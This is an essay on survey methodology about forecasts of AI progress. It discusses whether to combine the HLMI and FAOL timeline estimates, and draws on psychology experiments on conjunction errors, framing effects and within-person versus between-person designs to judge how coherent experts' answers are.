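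Adamczewski argues for combining the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, whose definitions are so close that he treats them as two wordings of one question. He also argues that one figure will become the headline whatever the survey team does, and that publishing two lets people pick the one they prefer. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for at least one of the milestones, and of these, six gave only HLMI and one gave both, though the sample is small. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* had already described its own headline HLMI forecast as "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL answers.

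Readers who see separate figures may also invent a reason for the gap between them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leads with the 2047 date and says that FAOL comes later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey's instructions for both milestones were to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Adamczewski adds that the survey team is inconsistent about whether a large gap between answers is a reason not to combine them. It keeps HLMI and FAOL separate because they drew such different answers, but its headline forecasts combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, even though one format gave a waiting time for HLMI twice as long as the other.

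A coherent person has to give matching answers in the two formats, because the milestone is the same in both. It is less certain that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. If respondents had two different events in mind, the combined curve is a forecast of neither, and its date depends on the weights. Adamczewski weighted the milestones equally, but pooling the answers without reweighting would have given HLMI about 69% of the total weight and produced an earlier date.

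Combining the answers also hides evidence about how reliable the forecasts are. Grace and colleagues argue that if a seemingly unimportant change of wording greatly changes the answers, even the aggregate answer to any one wording is probably not an accurate guide. Readers who see only 2073, rather than the two dates side by side, cannot take this into account. A single figure also doesn't prevent selective headlines. Within weeks, a forum post presented the reanalysis under the title *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, although no expert had changed an answer.

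The most serious objection is that the combined figures may not describe a stable expert opinion. Adamczewski shows the range of opinion as well as the middle of it. For 2048, the middle half of his individual curves runs from a 1% to a 60% chance that full automation is feasible. He calls this disagreement among experts, but grants that purists may prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", because part of the range comes from how the questions were worded.

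An extreme case shows why the purists have a point. Suppose every researcher would say 20 years if asked about tasks and 90 years if asked about occupations. If half were asked each question, the combined data would show two equal groups 70 years apart, even though all the researchers agreed with each other. In 2023 no respondent gave dates for both milestones, so we can't tell how much of Adamczewski's range comes from disagreement between people and how much from the same people's sensitivity to wording.

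Adamczewski replies that science routinely combines things that are alike in some ways and different in others, that an aggregate is necessary for a useful result, and that the separate figures should stay available. For someone who would otherwise quote 2047 alone, the combined forecast is probably an improvement, because it includes the answers that most citations leave out. It doesn't help determine whether researchers contradict themselves, because it averages away the differences that raise the question. The choice of whether to combine the figures will recur with each new edition of the survey. The results of the 2024 survey were out by November 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

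## Experiments that asked the same question between and within people

When separate groups answer different versions of a question, their answers often leave a wide range of possible values for the share of people who would contradict themselves. Psychologists can narrow this range by giving some participants one version and others both. The best-known experiments of this kind tested whether people follow the rule that a special case is never more likely than the general case.

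In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), participants read a short description of a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first.

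In the within-person test, the list contained both statements. In the between-person test, one group's list had the combined statement and another group's had its two parts separately. Both lists also included the same five other statements. Tversky and Kahneman expected the two groups to contradict each other, because Linda sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller. They also expected anyone who saw both statements to notice the overlap and apply the rule.

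Among undergraduates with no training in statistics, 88 people ranked both statements, giving the combined one an average rank of 3.3 and the plain one 4.4, where a lower number means more probable. The averages were the same when separate groups each ranked only one of the two statements. Of the 88 people who saw both, 89% ranked the combined statement as more probable, as did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics.

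Tversky and Kahneman called a violation of the conjunction rule a conjunction fallacy if one person made it in a direct comparison, and a conjunction error if an analyst inferred it from the answers of different groups.

A list of eight statements may hide the overlap, so they went on to make it harder to miss.

| Within-person task | Participants | Share who favored "bank teller and feminist" |
|---|---|---|
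| Choose the more probable of two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate both statements on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate both, with the plain one reworded as "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate both statements on a nine-point scale | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

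The errors depended on the description of Linda. When Tversky and Kahneman called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

They also asked 103 internists to rank possible symptoms by probability in five medical cases, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung after gallbladder surgery. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such a patient, while shortness of breath is typical. Each physician first saw two or three cases in the between-person format, where the list had either the unusual symptom alone or a pair combining it with a typical one. The remaining cases used the within-person format, which listed both the unusual symptom and the pair. The pair had an average rank of 2.8 against 4.3 for the unusual symptom in the between-person format, and 2.7 against 4.6 in the within-person format. When physicians saw both, an average of 91% broke the rule, with a range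 of 73% to 100% across cases.

Tversky and Kahneman checked whether the physicians had taken "partial paralysis" to mean partial paralysis and no other symptom. Of the 62 they asked, 60 said they had assumed it would be among the patient's symptoms. In a discussion with another 24 physicians who had made the same error, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and nobody defended their answers.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

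The closest precedent for the AI surveys is an experiment at the Second International Congress on Forecasting, held in Istanbul in July 1982. Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants. Most were professional analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work.

One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations between the two superpowers would happen that year. Both groups answered on a nine-category scale from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more".

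The average estimate for the suspension was 0.14%. For the invasion together with the suspension, it was 0.47%, more than three times as high, and the difference was statistically significant. Both figures are geometric means, which average the logarithms of the answers so that a few high estimates do not dominate many tiny ones. The second event is a special case of the first, since relations could be suspended without an invasion.

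A second pair of questions produced a smaller gap. The average estimate was 0.22% for a 30% drop in American oil consumption in 1983, and 0.36% for the same drop together with a dramatic increase in oil prices. Three months earlier, Tversky and Kahneman had run a similar experiment with 245 students at the University of British Columbia. In one comparison, some students gave an average probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, while others gave 3.1% to an earthquake in California that causes such a flood.

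Nobody in these experiments estimated both events, so the number of forecasters with contradictory views is unknown. But chance aside, the special case could not have the higher geometric mean unless some forecasters would rate it above the general case if asked about each separately. The size of the gap also sets a minimum for their share. If the lowest category counts as 0.01% and the highest as 50%, one person's two answers could differ by at most a factor of 5,000. An average difference of a factor of 3.4 then means that at least 14% of forecasters would rate the special case higher, before allowing for sampling error. The true share could be far larger.

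This design also rules out a common excuse for rating "invasion and suspension" above "suspension". Someone comparing the two might read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", and so reasonably rate it lower. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that the group asked about "suspension" never saw the other statement, so it had no reason to read the question that way.

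Another possible explanation is that a forecaster asked only about a suspension may not think of an invasion of Poland as a way it could happen. The longer question gives her that possibility. If she had seen both questions, she might have raised her estimate of the suspension to match. Tversky and Kahneman similarly suggest that the gap was smaller for the oil questions because a big fall in consumption brings a price rise to mind even when the question does not mention it.

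The two extinction questions in the 2022 ESPAI have the same structure, since the narrower one names a cause, and the more specific event again received the higher figure. Tversky and Kahneman, however, chose their scenarios because they expected them to produce errors. They warn that their problems do not give an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are, so the threefold gap in Istanbul is a poor guide to the size of gap to expect in an AI survey.

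### Following a rule and judging spontaneously

When only one design finds a contradiction, it isn't obvious which design describes the person better. Tversky and Kahneman argue that the two designs measure different things. The between-person test measures whether the judgments people make one at a time are consistent with each other. The within-person test measures whether people who can compare two events do so, and whether a rule then overrides their first impression.

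They consider the between-person test more realistic because a physician, judge or political analyst normally concentrates on one event and has no reason to look for a more specific version that would seem more likely. Even a careful person could hardly check every such version. In one between-person test, 53 students estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel have "n" as the sixth letter, and their median answer was 4.7. Another 52 students estimated how many seven-letter words end in "ing", and their median was 13.4. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but words ending in "ing" are much easier to think of.

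Kahneman's *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice* uses accessibility, the ease with which a thought comes to mind, to explain why people sometimes correct their intuitive impressions but usually do not. Impressions come to mind easily, while a rule comes to mind only in some settings. Kahneman and the psychologist Shane Frederick later defended between-person designs partly because a participant who sees both versions may work out what the experiment is about.

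The results for people with statistical training fit this account. In the between-person tests, they ranked the statements about Linda almost exactly as untrained students did. They did better only when they saw the two statements side by side and the overlap was plain. Their training let them recognize the rule in that case, but it had not changed which description seemed more like Linda.

Critics, including the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, object to the label "fallacy". They argue that "probable" has several meanings in ordinary language, only some of them mathematical. A participant who thinks she is being asked which statement is more plausible, given Linda's description, makes no error by choosing the feminist bank teller. On this view, the experiments partly measure how people interpret the word "probable".

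Their best evidence comes from an effect that Tversky and Kahneman discovered. Students answering a question about a health survey estimated what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of 147 students, 65% gave the second group a higher percentage than the first. When the question instead described 100 men and asked how many fell into each group, only 25% of 117 students made this error. The rate fell to 11% among another 360 students, who also estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55.

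Tversky and Kahneman think this drop occurs because counting individuals helps people see that one group lies inside the other. Gigerenzer and Hertwig think the main reason is that "how many" has fewer possible meanings than "how probable". Both explanations predict the drop, so the drop alone doesn't show which is right.

An experiment with dice counts against the view that the error comes entirely from misreading the word "probability", because its question didn't mention probability. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times. Participants chose one of three sequences and would win $25 if it appeared. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same with a green added at the front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, so it is the worse bet. But it contains a larger share of green, and 65%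 of the 125 students who played for real money chose it.

The argument about wording is weaker for the AI surveys, where respondents type a percentage for a defined event, though they may still treat the number as a measure of how plausible a story sounds. The counting format would be hard to use in these surveys, because extinction is a single event, with no group of cases to count.

Between-person designs also have critics. *Are within-subjects designs transparent?* (Lambdin and Shaffer, 2009) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked separate groups how large a number seemed. The group that rated 9 gave it a higher rating than the other group gave 221. This doesn't show that people believe 9 is larger than 221, because the first group presumably compared 9 with other single-digit numbers and the second compared 221 with other three-digit numbers. The AI results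 are less exposed to this problem because percentages are a firmer scale than "large" or "small". But a researcher who has never thought about extinction also needs something to compare it with, and the wording of the question may determine what that is.

### When the same person sees both frames

Experiments on framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by wording that should make no difference, show more clearly what happens to a person's second answer. Most use a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, participants choose between a program that will save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other version describes the same two programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people will die, and under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds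 chance that all 600 will. People tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave both versions to 292 Princeton undergraduates in random order, about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between. Because the order was random, the first answers alone form a between-person experiment. In those answers, 25% chose the gamble in the version about lives saved and 57% in the version about deaths. By the reasoning behind the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, at least 32% of students would choose the gamble in the deaths version but not in the lives-saved version if they saw each version alone, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

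Of the students, 72% chose the same program both times. About 21% switched in the expected direction and about 7% switched the other way, a net shift of 14 points, which is less than half of the 32-point gap between the first answers. So asking the same students both questions probably missed some whose separate answers would have conflicted, because their first answer influenced their second.

LeBoeuf and Shafir found the same pattern, though weaker, when the students voted for one of two political candidates and the two versions differed in which candidate represented the status quo. Lambdin and Shaffer ran a similar comparison with 89 undergraduates at Wichita State University, using the disease problem and a choice between lotteries in which participants draw a colored marble from a jar. One lottery in each pair is plainly better, but one version describes some of the outcomes in combined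 form, which makes the worse lottery look more attractive.

| Problem | Gap between groups, first answers only | Gap between versions, all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Disease (LeBoeuf and Shafir) | 32 points | 14 points |
| Candidates (LeBoeuf and Shafir) | 16 points | 5 points |
| Disease (Lambdin and Shaffer) | 49 points | 28 points |
| Marble lotteries (Lambdin and Shaffer) | 57 points | 63 points |

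(A gap is the difference between the shares choosing a given option in the two versions. The figures in the last column for LeBoeuf and Shafir follow from the shares of students who switched in each direction.)

In the first three rows, the effect shrinks by roughly two fifths to two thirds when the same people answer both versions. It doesn't shrink for the lotteries. In that experiment, 96% of the students chose the better lottery in one version and 33% in the other, so at least 63% must have chosen differently in the two versions, even though each student saw both in one short survey. Combining the outcomes apparently kept the students from noticing that the two versions offered the same lotteries, so they saw no contradiction to correct.

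Researchers commonly assume that participants in a within-person test will discover its purpose and override their first answer to make their choices coherent. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, describe this assumption as the reason for inserting unrelated questions or a delay between the two versions. Lambdin and Shaffer tested how easily participants discover the purpose. They explained to 72 psychology students what a research hypothesis is, showed them both versions of each problem, and asked what the experimenter hoped to find. Only 32% gave a roughly correct answer for the disease problem, and 3% did for the lotteries. Putting both versions on one page or two made no detectable difference, although the study was too small to detect gaps much under 20 points. So the smaller effects in the table don't necessarily come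 from students who guessed the purpose. Some may have remembered their first choice and stuck to it.

Consistency also matters only if the respondent sees the two versions as equivalent. In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) gave 31 undergraduates both versions of nine problems, then showed them each pair together and asked whether the two situations called for the same treatment. In the disease problem, 65% had given different answers, but only 10% thought the answers should differ. Frisch calls this a true framing effect. In another problem, the students estimated how often they would play tennis with a painful elbow. Their answers differed in 77% of cases depending on whether they had paid $300 for a club membership, and most of the students whose answers differed thought the payment should matter. Economists think it should not, since the money is gone either way, but the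 students were not contradicting themselves. Frisch calls this a pseudo framing effect.

The 65% is much higher than the 28% who switched programs at Princeton, partly because Frisch's students rated their preference from 1 to 10, so moving from 6 to 7 counted as a different answer. A survey that asked AI researchers for exact probabilities would have the same problem, because some differences between one person's two answers would be ordinary imprecision.

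Frisch's distinction applies to the dispute over HLMI and FAOL. Suppose researchers gave different dates for the two milestones and then saw the definitions together. If they agreed that the dates should match, the gap would be a true framing effect. If they said that automating every occupation should take longer than automating every task, the gap would reflect a difference in what they thought the questions meant.

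### From students to experts

Most of the within-person evidence comes from undergraduates, and AI researchers have far more training in probability. Whether that helps depends on the design.

LeBoeuf and Shafir used a standard questionnaire to measure how much each student enjoys effortful thinking. Among students who scored high, 79% gave consistent answers to the two versions of the disease problem, compared with 65% of those who scored low. But the high scorers' first answers, given before they saw the second version, depended on the wording just as much as the low scorers' did. In a separate between-person study of 365 undergraduates and seven problems, neither a high score nor an instruction to explain one's choice reliably reduced the effect of wording.

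Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found in seven studies that many classic biases, including conjunction and framing effects, were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. *What intelligence tests miss*, written by Stanovich's group and published by the British Psychological Society, adds that this holds when the experiments are between-person. An earlier paper by Stanovich and West had found that people with greater cognitive ability were less prone to framing effects, but each participant in that study had seen both versions. LeBoeuf and Shafir argue that this difference in design explains the apparent conflict. They also cite an experiment by Levin and colleagues in which people who enjoy effortful thinking were no more consistent than others when a week separated the two versions.

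Knowing the subject does little to prevent incoherence in between-person tests. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite eight studies to support their claim that experts are as likely as novices to be swayed by how a problem is framed. The Istanbul forecasters and the physicians provide further evidence, from tests of the rule on special cases.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, point out that philosophers had used framing effects to argue that moral judgments are unreliable, though every earlier experiment on those effects had compared different people. They argue that such experiments cannot accurately measure how far the effects extend. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2024), in *The wisdom of the coherent*, work on improving the accuracy of pooled judgments by giving more weight to people whose answers are coherent. This method requires each person to answer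 more than one question from a related set.

Among the participants in the within-person tests, the 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses are probably the most similar to AI researchers. About a third of them rated "bank teller and feminist" above "bank teller", even with both statements in front of them. If a survey showed AI researchers the general and the specific extinction question together, most would probably obey the rule, but it isn't safe to assume that nearly all would. The physicians knew their subject well and saw both items in one list, yet they broke the rule in 91% of cases. A long questionnaire that places the two extinction questions far apart would be closer to the physicians' task than to a direct comparison. When each researcher sees only one of the questions, as in ESPAI, these experiments give little reason to expect statistical training to make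 the two groups' answers consistent.

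## How one question changes the answer to the next

A researcher who sees both extinction questions may adjust her second answer to fit her first, which she can't do if she sees only one, so the questionnaire affects the number she gives.

### The comparisons that a single question brings to mind

In 1999, Birnbaum reported that separate groups rate 9 as larger than 221, and the finding became a standard warning against comparing different people's answers. Each participant rated one number on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). Birnbaum's explanation, that each number brings to mind its own range of comparison, turns out to be wrong for this pair. In *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment online with 444 people and then with another 396, changing only how people gave their ratings.

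| Response scale | Average rating of 9 | Average rating of 221 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10, first experiment | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Slider without numbers, recorded as 1 to 10 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 1 to 10, second experiment | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 29 | 218 |

The odd result appears only on the original scale. In the first experiment, 60 of the 110 people who rated the number 9 on that scale gave it a 9. They apparently mistook the scale for the range of numbers under discussion, which nobody could do with 221.

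Birnbaum's general point held in other examples. Using the slider, Leong and colleagues found that people shown −2 rated it higher on average than other people rated 2 (2.4 against 1.6). Anyone judging −2 has to think of negative numbers, and −2 is large compared with many of those. The number 9 also got a higher rating than 009, probably because the zeros made people think of three-digit numbers. The participants almost certainly all knew that 2 is larger than −2, so two groups can contradict each other even though no member of either would accept the contradiction. The failure with 9 and 221 also shows that it is hard to guess which questions will have this effect without testing them.

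Percentages are less open to interpretation than a word like "large", but a researcher might still judge the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it with nuclear war and pandemics, and the risk of losing control of AI by comparing it with other ways AI could go wrong.

The behavioral scientist Christopher Hsee studied a related effect, in which people's preferences reverse between joint evaluation, where they see two options together, and separate evaluation, where each person sees only one. In a well-known example, one dictionary has 10,000 entries and looks new, and another has 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who see only one dictionary offer more for the intact one, since they can judge a cover's condition but don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. People who see both offer more for the larger one.

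Leong and colleagues cite work by two members of their team, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, which suggests that some of these reversals are illusions. A person who sees a second option learns something about what such products are usually like, and she can reasonably revise her estimate without ever having ranked the two options the other way. An AI researcher might likewise learn from a second question that reminds her of a danger she had overlooked.

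Greenwald (1976) argues in *Within-Subjects Designs* that a participant who gets a single treatment still has a context, namely that treatment. For example, people who always wait the same time for a signal learn when to expect it, and this affects how fast they react. He therefore rejects treating the answers of separate groups as a pure standard for judging paired answers.

Greenwald advises considering which design resembles the situation the results are supposed to describe. People usually see political messages from several sources at once, as in a newspaper, so an experiment on source credibility may be more realistic if each participant sees several sources. Forecasters sometimes consider one question alone and sometimes compare several. A researcher answering a journalist's question about extinction is in much the same position as an ESPAI respondent, while one writing a report on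 AI risk would compare several scenarios.

### How the first answer affects the second

Greenwald uses "carry-over" narrowly, to mean that one treatment is still having an effect when the next begins, as when a drug has not left the body. He treats practice and a greater awareness of the differences between treatments as separate problems. In surveys, the term covers any influence of an earlier question on a later answer.

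An earlier question can influence a later answer through the ideas it raises, such as the danger of losing control of AI. This can happen even in a survey that never asks anyone both versions of a question. In ESPAI, for example, respondents think about four occupations just before they estimate when full automation of labor (FAOL) will arrive.

The wish to look consistent also influences the second answer. A respondent who remembers typing 5% may type something close to 5% again without thinking the second question through. She may also guess what the survey team wants to know. In Greenwald's example, a study of lighting and productivity, workers who notice the light changing may form a theory about the study and act on it. Many people with training in probability would see two nearly identical questions about extinction as a test of coherence.

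A final concern is fatigue, since every added question makes a survey longer. Diaz and Rossiter (2025), in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, repeated three published political science experiments, randomly giving some participants extra questions before the treatment. In two single-session surveys, the extra questions made the questionnaires 43% and 50% longer, but fewer than 1% of participants dropped out under any design. In the third, a three-session study, 13.0% of participants dropped out of the standard version and 14.2% dropped out of the version with extra questions. These results suggest that extra questions cause few people to drop out, but tired respondents can also stay and answer carelessly.

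### Random order, first answers and filler questions

The usual remedy is to randomize which question comes first. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out what this achieves. Let *τ* be the average amount by which people's answers to version B exceed their answers to version A when they see each one alone. Let *c*ᴮ be the average change in the answer to B from having seen A first, and *c*ᴬ the average change in the answer to A from having seen B first. If equal numbers of people see each order, the average gap between the versions is:

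- *τ* among first answers
- *τ* + *c*ᴮ − *c*ᴬ among second answers
- *τ* + (*c*ᴮ − *c*ᴬ)/2 among all answers together

Random order therefore removes carry-over from the combined estimate only if *c*ᴮ and *c*ᴬ are equal. That is plausible for fatigue, which might change both answers in the same way, but not for the wish to be consistent. Suppose researchers would put 5% on extinction in general and 10% on extinction through loss of control if asked each question alone, and that everyone moves their second answer 2 points toward their first. Those who begin with the general question then say 5% and 8%, and those who begin with the narrow one say 10% and 7%. The gap is 5 points among first answers, 1 point among second answers and 3 points overall. Moving toward the first answer lowers the narrow estimate and raises the general one, so both effects shrink the gap instead of canceling.

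LeBoeuf and Shafir's results for the disease problem fit this pattern. The gap was 32 points among first answers and 14 points overall. If half the students saw each order, the gap among second answers must have been about −4 points, which is close to zero.

Analysts can avoid the problem by using only the first answers, which Liu and Zhang point out remain a valid between-person experiment whatever happens afterwards. But this discards half the data, and analysts can again only estimate bounds on the share of incoherent people.

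Many analysts instead test for carry-over and combine all the answers if they find none, which Liu and Zhang show is unreliable. In data from a real experiment, they subtracted 0.2 points, on a three-point scale, from the second answers of everyone who saw the questions in one of the two orders. The test did not detect the change, although it was more than half as large as the wording effect under study. Liu and Zhang recommend arguing from the subject matter that carry-over should be similar in both orders, and reporting how much it would have to differ to overturn the conclusion.

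Survey designers use filler questions and delays to make respondents forget their first answer. Greenwald notes that separating treatments in time helps only if their effects wear off. A researcher may forget that she typed 5%, but she is less likely to forget that loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction. A long delay also creates a problem because her opinion may really change in the meantime.

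### The gain in precision

Despite these problems, pairing is attractive because people differ so much, and their differences add noise to a comparison of two groups. When each person answers both questions, someone who is pessimistic about everything raises both averages, so her pessimism drops out of the difference between them.

Suppose 300 researchers take part, and the answers to each extinction question have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If 150 people answer each question, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

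20²/150 + 20²/150 ≈ 5.3

The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of this, or 2.3 points. Now suppose that all 300 answer both questions and that the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.7. The variance of one person's difference is 20² + 20² − 2 × 0.7 × 20 × 20 = 240, so the variance of the average difference is

240/300 = 0.8

The standard error falls to 0.9 points. To do as well with separate groups, the survey would need 2,000 people instead of 300. A factor of two comes from getting two answers from each person, since even with no correlation, 300 people answering both questions would give the same precision as 600 answering one each. The rest comes from the correlation.

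Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012) discuss how to choose between the two designs. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, sets out three extra assumptions that a within-person comparison requires. Everyone must stay until the end, answers must not change over time for other reasons, and the effect of the first treatment must not persist. If all three hold, researchers can also see how each person's two answers are related. List considers the last assumption the hardest to satisfy, and it would be especially doubtful if a survey put two extinction questions on the same page.

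### Experiments that compared the two designs

*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) is the most influential test of these worries. It reports six survey experiments, two with students and four with online participants, comparing the standard design, which measures each person's opinion once, with designs that measure it twice. The estimated effects did not differ significantly between designs. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% probability would take about 1,000 people in the standard design but 200 to 600 with repeated measurement, depending on how strongly the two answers correlate. The paper advises researchers to measure twice "whenever possible".

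Only one of the six experiments gave the same people two versions of a question, which is the case that matters for ESPAI. Respondents said whether the government should spend more on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". Liu and Zhang reanalyzed the answers of 453 people who saw both wordings. They found that support for "welfare" was 0.289 points lower on the three-point scale among first answers and 0.278 points lower across all answers. Using all answers reduced the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033. The first answer seems to have had little effect on the second, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

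*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports six experiments with 13,163 American adults from three survey companies. Each person took part in all six, answering once in two randomly chosen experiments and twice in the other four. On average, measuring twice made the effects about 20% smaller (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%) and roughly halved the standard errors.

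In three of the experiments, people saw two versions of a question. The table shows how much the gap between answers to the two versions changed when each person answered both instead of one.

| Versions compared | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on "welfare" or "assistance to the poor" | −21% | −33% | −20% |
| Affirmative action for racial minorities or for women | −17% | −43% | −15% |
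| Opioid clinic a quarter mile or two miles away | −11% | +77% | +8% |

The clinic question is the exception. Among the Prolific participants, the gap grew from 7 to 13 points on a 100-point scale when people saw both distances, possibly because the second version drew their attention to distance, as Greenwald's account of heightened awareness would predict. The average reduction across the three experiments is 15%, which is not statistically significant. Without this outlier, the reduction is 23% and significant.

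Jordan and colleagues also varied how many other items came between the two measurements. Each additional item reduced the effect by only about 1% of its average size, although these items often belonged to other experiments with repeated questions, which may have had their own influence. Filler within a single survey therefore seems to be a weak remedy.

There is some evidence on whether the wish to be consistent is responsible. In the three experiments that repeated an identical question after giving people new information, 30% of answers changed. Half of the people whose answers changed said their opinion had stayed the same, and only 39% correctly reported the direction of the change. Many people evidently don't remember their first answer well enough to match it. Jordan and colleagues found that measuring twice reduced the effect by 54% among people whose reports were accurate and by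 2% among the rest. This fits the idea that people who remember their answers try to stick to them. But the information affected who reported accurately, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and Jordan and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

They still recommend repeated measurement for most purposes, because the gain in precision usually outweighs a small bias. The revised version of the study, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, keeps that advice for "many" applications.

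Whether asking everyone both questions gives a better estimate than using separate groups depends on the size of the survey. In the example with 300 researchers, suppose that the true average gap between the questions is 5 points and that asking both shrinks it by 20%, or 1 point. The typical error, counting both chance and bias, is then 1.3 points with paired answers and 2.3 points with separate groups. More respondents reduce the chance error but not the bias, so above about 1,360 people the separate groups have the smaller typical error. ESPAI's general and loss-of-control questions together drew 311 answers in 2022 and 1,982 in 2023. On these assumptions, pairing would have estimated the average gap clearly better in 2022, but no better in 2023.

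Counting incoherent individuals requires both answers from the same person. A survey could use the design of Jordan and colleagues, randomly giving some researchers one extinction question and others both, in random order. The first group's answers would show how people respond to each question alone, and the second group's would show how the two answers pair up. Comparing the groups would show how much answering the first question changed the answer to the second.

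## Timeline forecasts compared between random groups

The timeline forecasts in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys contain two contradictions. Respondents asked about FAOL predicted it would arrive decades later than other respondents predicted for HLMI. Respondents asked how likely a milestone was by given years also predicted later arrival than those asked in which year it would reach given probabilities. Nobody answered both versions of either question, so the group results can only set limits on how many researchers would have contradicted themselves.

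### Every task and every occupation

Grace and colleagues give these aggregate forecasts for the three editions.

| Edition | HLMI answers | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL answers | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 97 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 202 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

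(The 2016 counts are of all answers, before any cleaning. Grace and colleagues also give the 2016 date for FAOL as 2136 in one place.)

The 50% date for FAOL falls 77 years after the date for HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after in 2022 and 69 years after in 2023. The 10% dates are much closer, between 10 and 21 years apart. The 50% date for FAOL is also less stable, moving by 26 years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys while the date for HLMI moved by one.

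The exact year 2116 is not very reliable, because for many respondents the 50% date comes from a fitted curve that runs far past their last answer. In the fixed-years format, the last FAOL question is about 50 years ahead, and the median answer to it in 2023 was only 10%. But the gap is just as clear in the raw answers. Among people who received fixed probabilities in 2023, the median time until a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL.

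The order of the two dates makes this a contradiction. If every occupation is a task or a bundle of tasks, FAOL must have arrived by the time HLMI does. The reverse doesn't follow, because machines could do every job while lacking a skill that nobody pays people for. The definitions also support this order, since HLMI requires machines that can do the work, while FAOL requires only that people could build them. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes HLMI as "logically required to be after" FAOL.

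By the rule about special cases, a researcher who accepts this reasoning must give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI at every date. But a researcher could reject it because she thinks an occupation involves things that don't count as tasks, such as taking responsibility for a patient or handling whatever comes up during a shift. Machines might then do every well-defined task and still be unable to replace a nurse, so a later date for FAOL would be coherent.

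The reversal appears even when respondents are asked about a single occupation. In 2016, the median respondent in the FAOL group gave 50 years for a 50% chance that machines could fully automate the job of AI researcher. The median for respondents asked about every task (HLMI) was 40 years, and those tasks presumably include the ones AI researchers do. In the 2023 aggregate forecasts, full automation of AI researchers' and surgeons' jobs again comes later than HLMI. So the gap can't come entirely from respondents finding it hard to imagine the automation of all occupations.

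### Four possible causes

Grace and colleagues mention four possible causes of the gap. Two are differences in how the survey presents the questions, and two are ways respondents may have misread them.

The first difference is that the HLMI question told respondents to assume undisrupted science, and the FAOL question did not. Someone who expected a war or a collapse to stop research could therefore coherently give a later date for FAOL. But the disruption would have to be very likely. Suppose a researcher gave the 2023 medians, 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for FAOL within 50. If science is undisrupted, she gives HLMI at least a 50% chance within 50 years, and HLMI implies FAOL. Her overall probability of FAOL is therefore at least half her probability that science continues undisrupted. For that to be no more than 10%, she must think a major disruption within 50 years is at least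 80% likely. With the 2016 medians for 20 years ahead, which were 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, the required chance of disruption is 99.9%. Hardly anyone can have believed that, so the instruction explains at most a small part of the gap.

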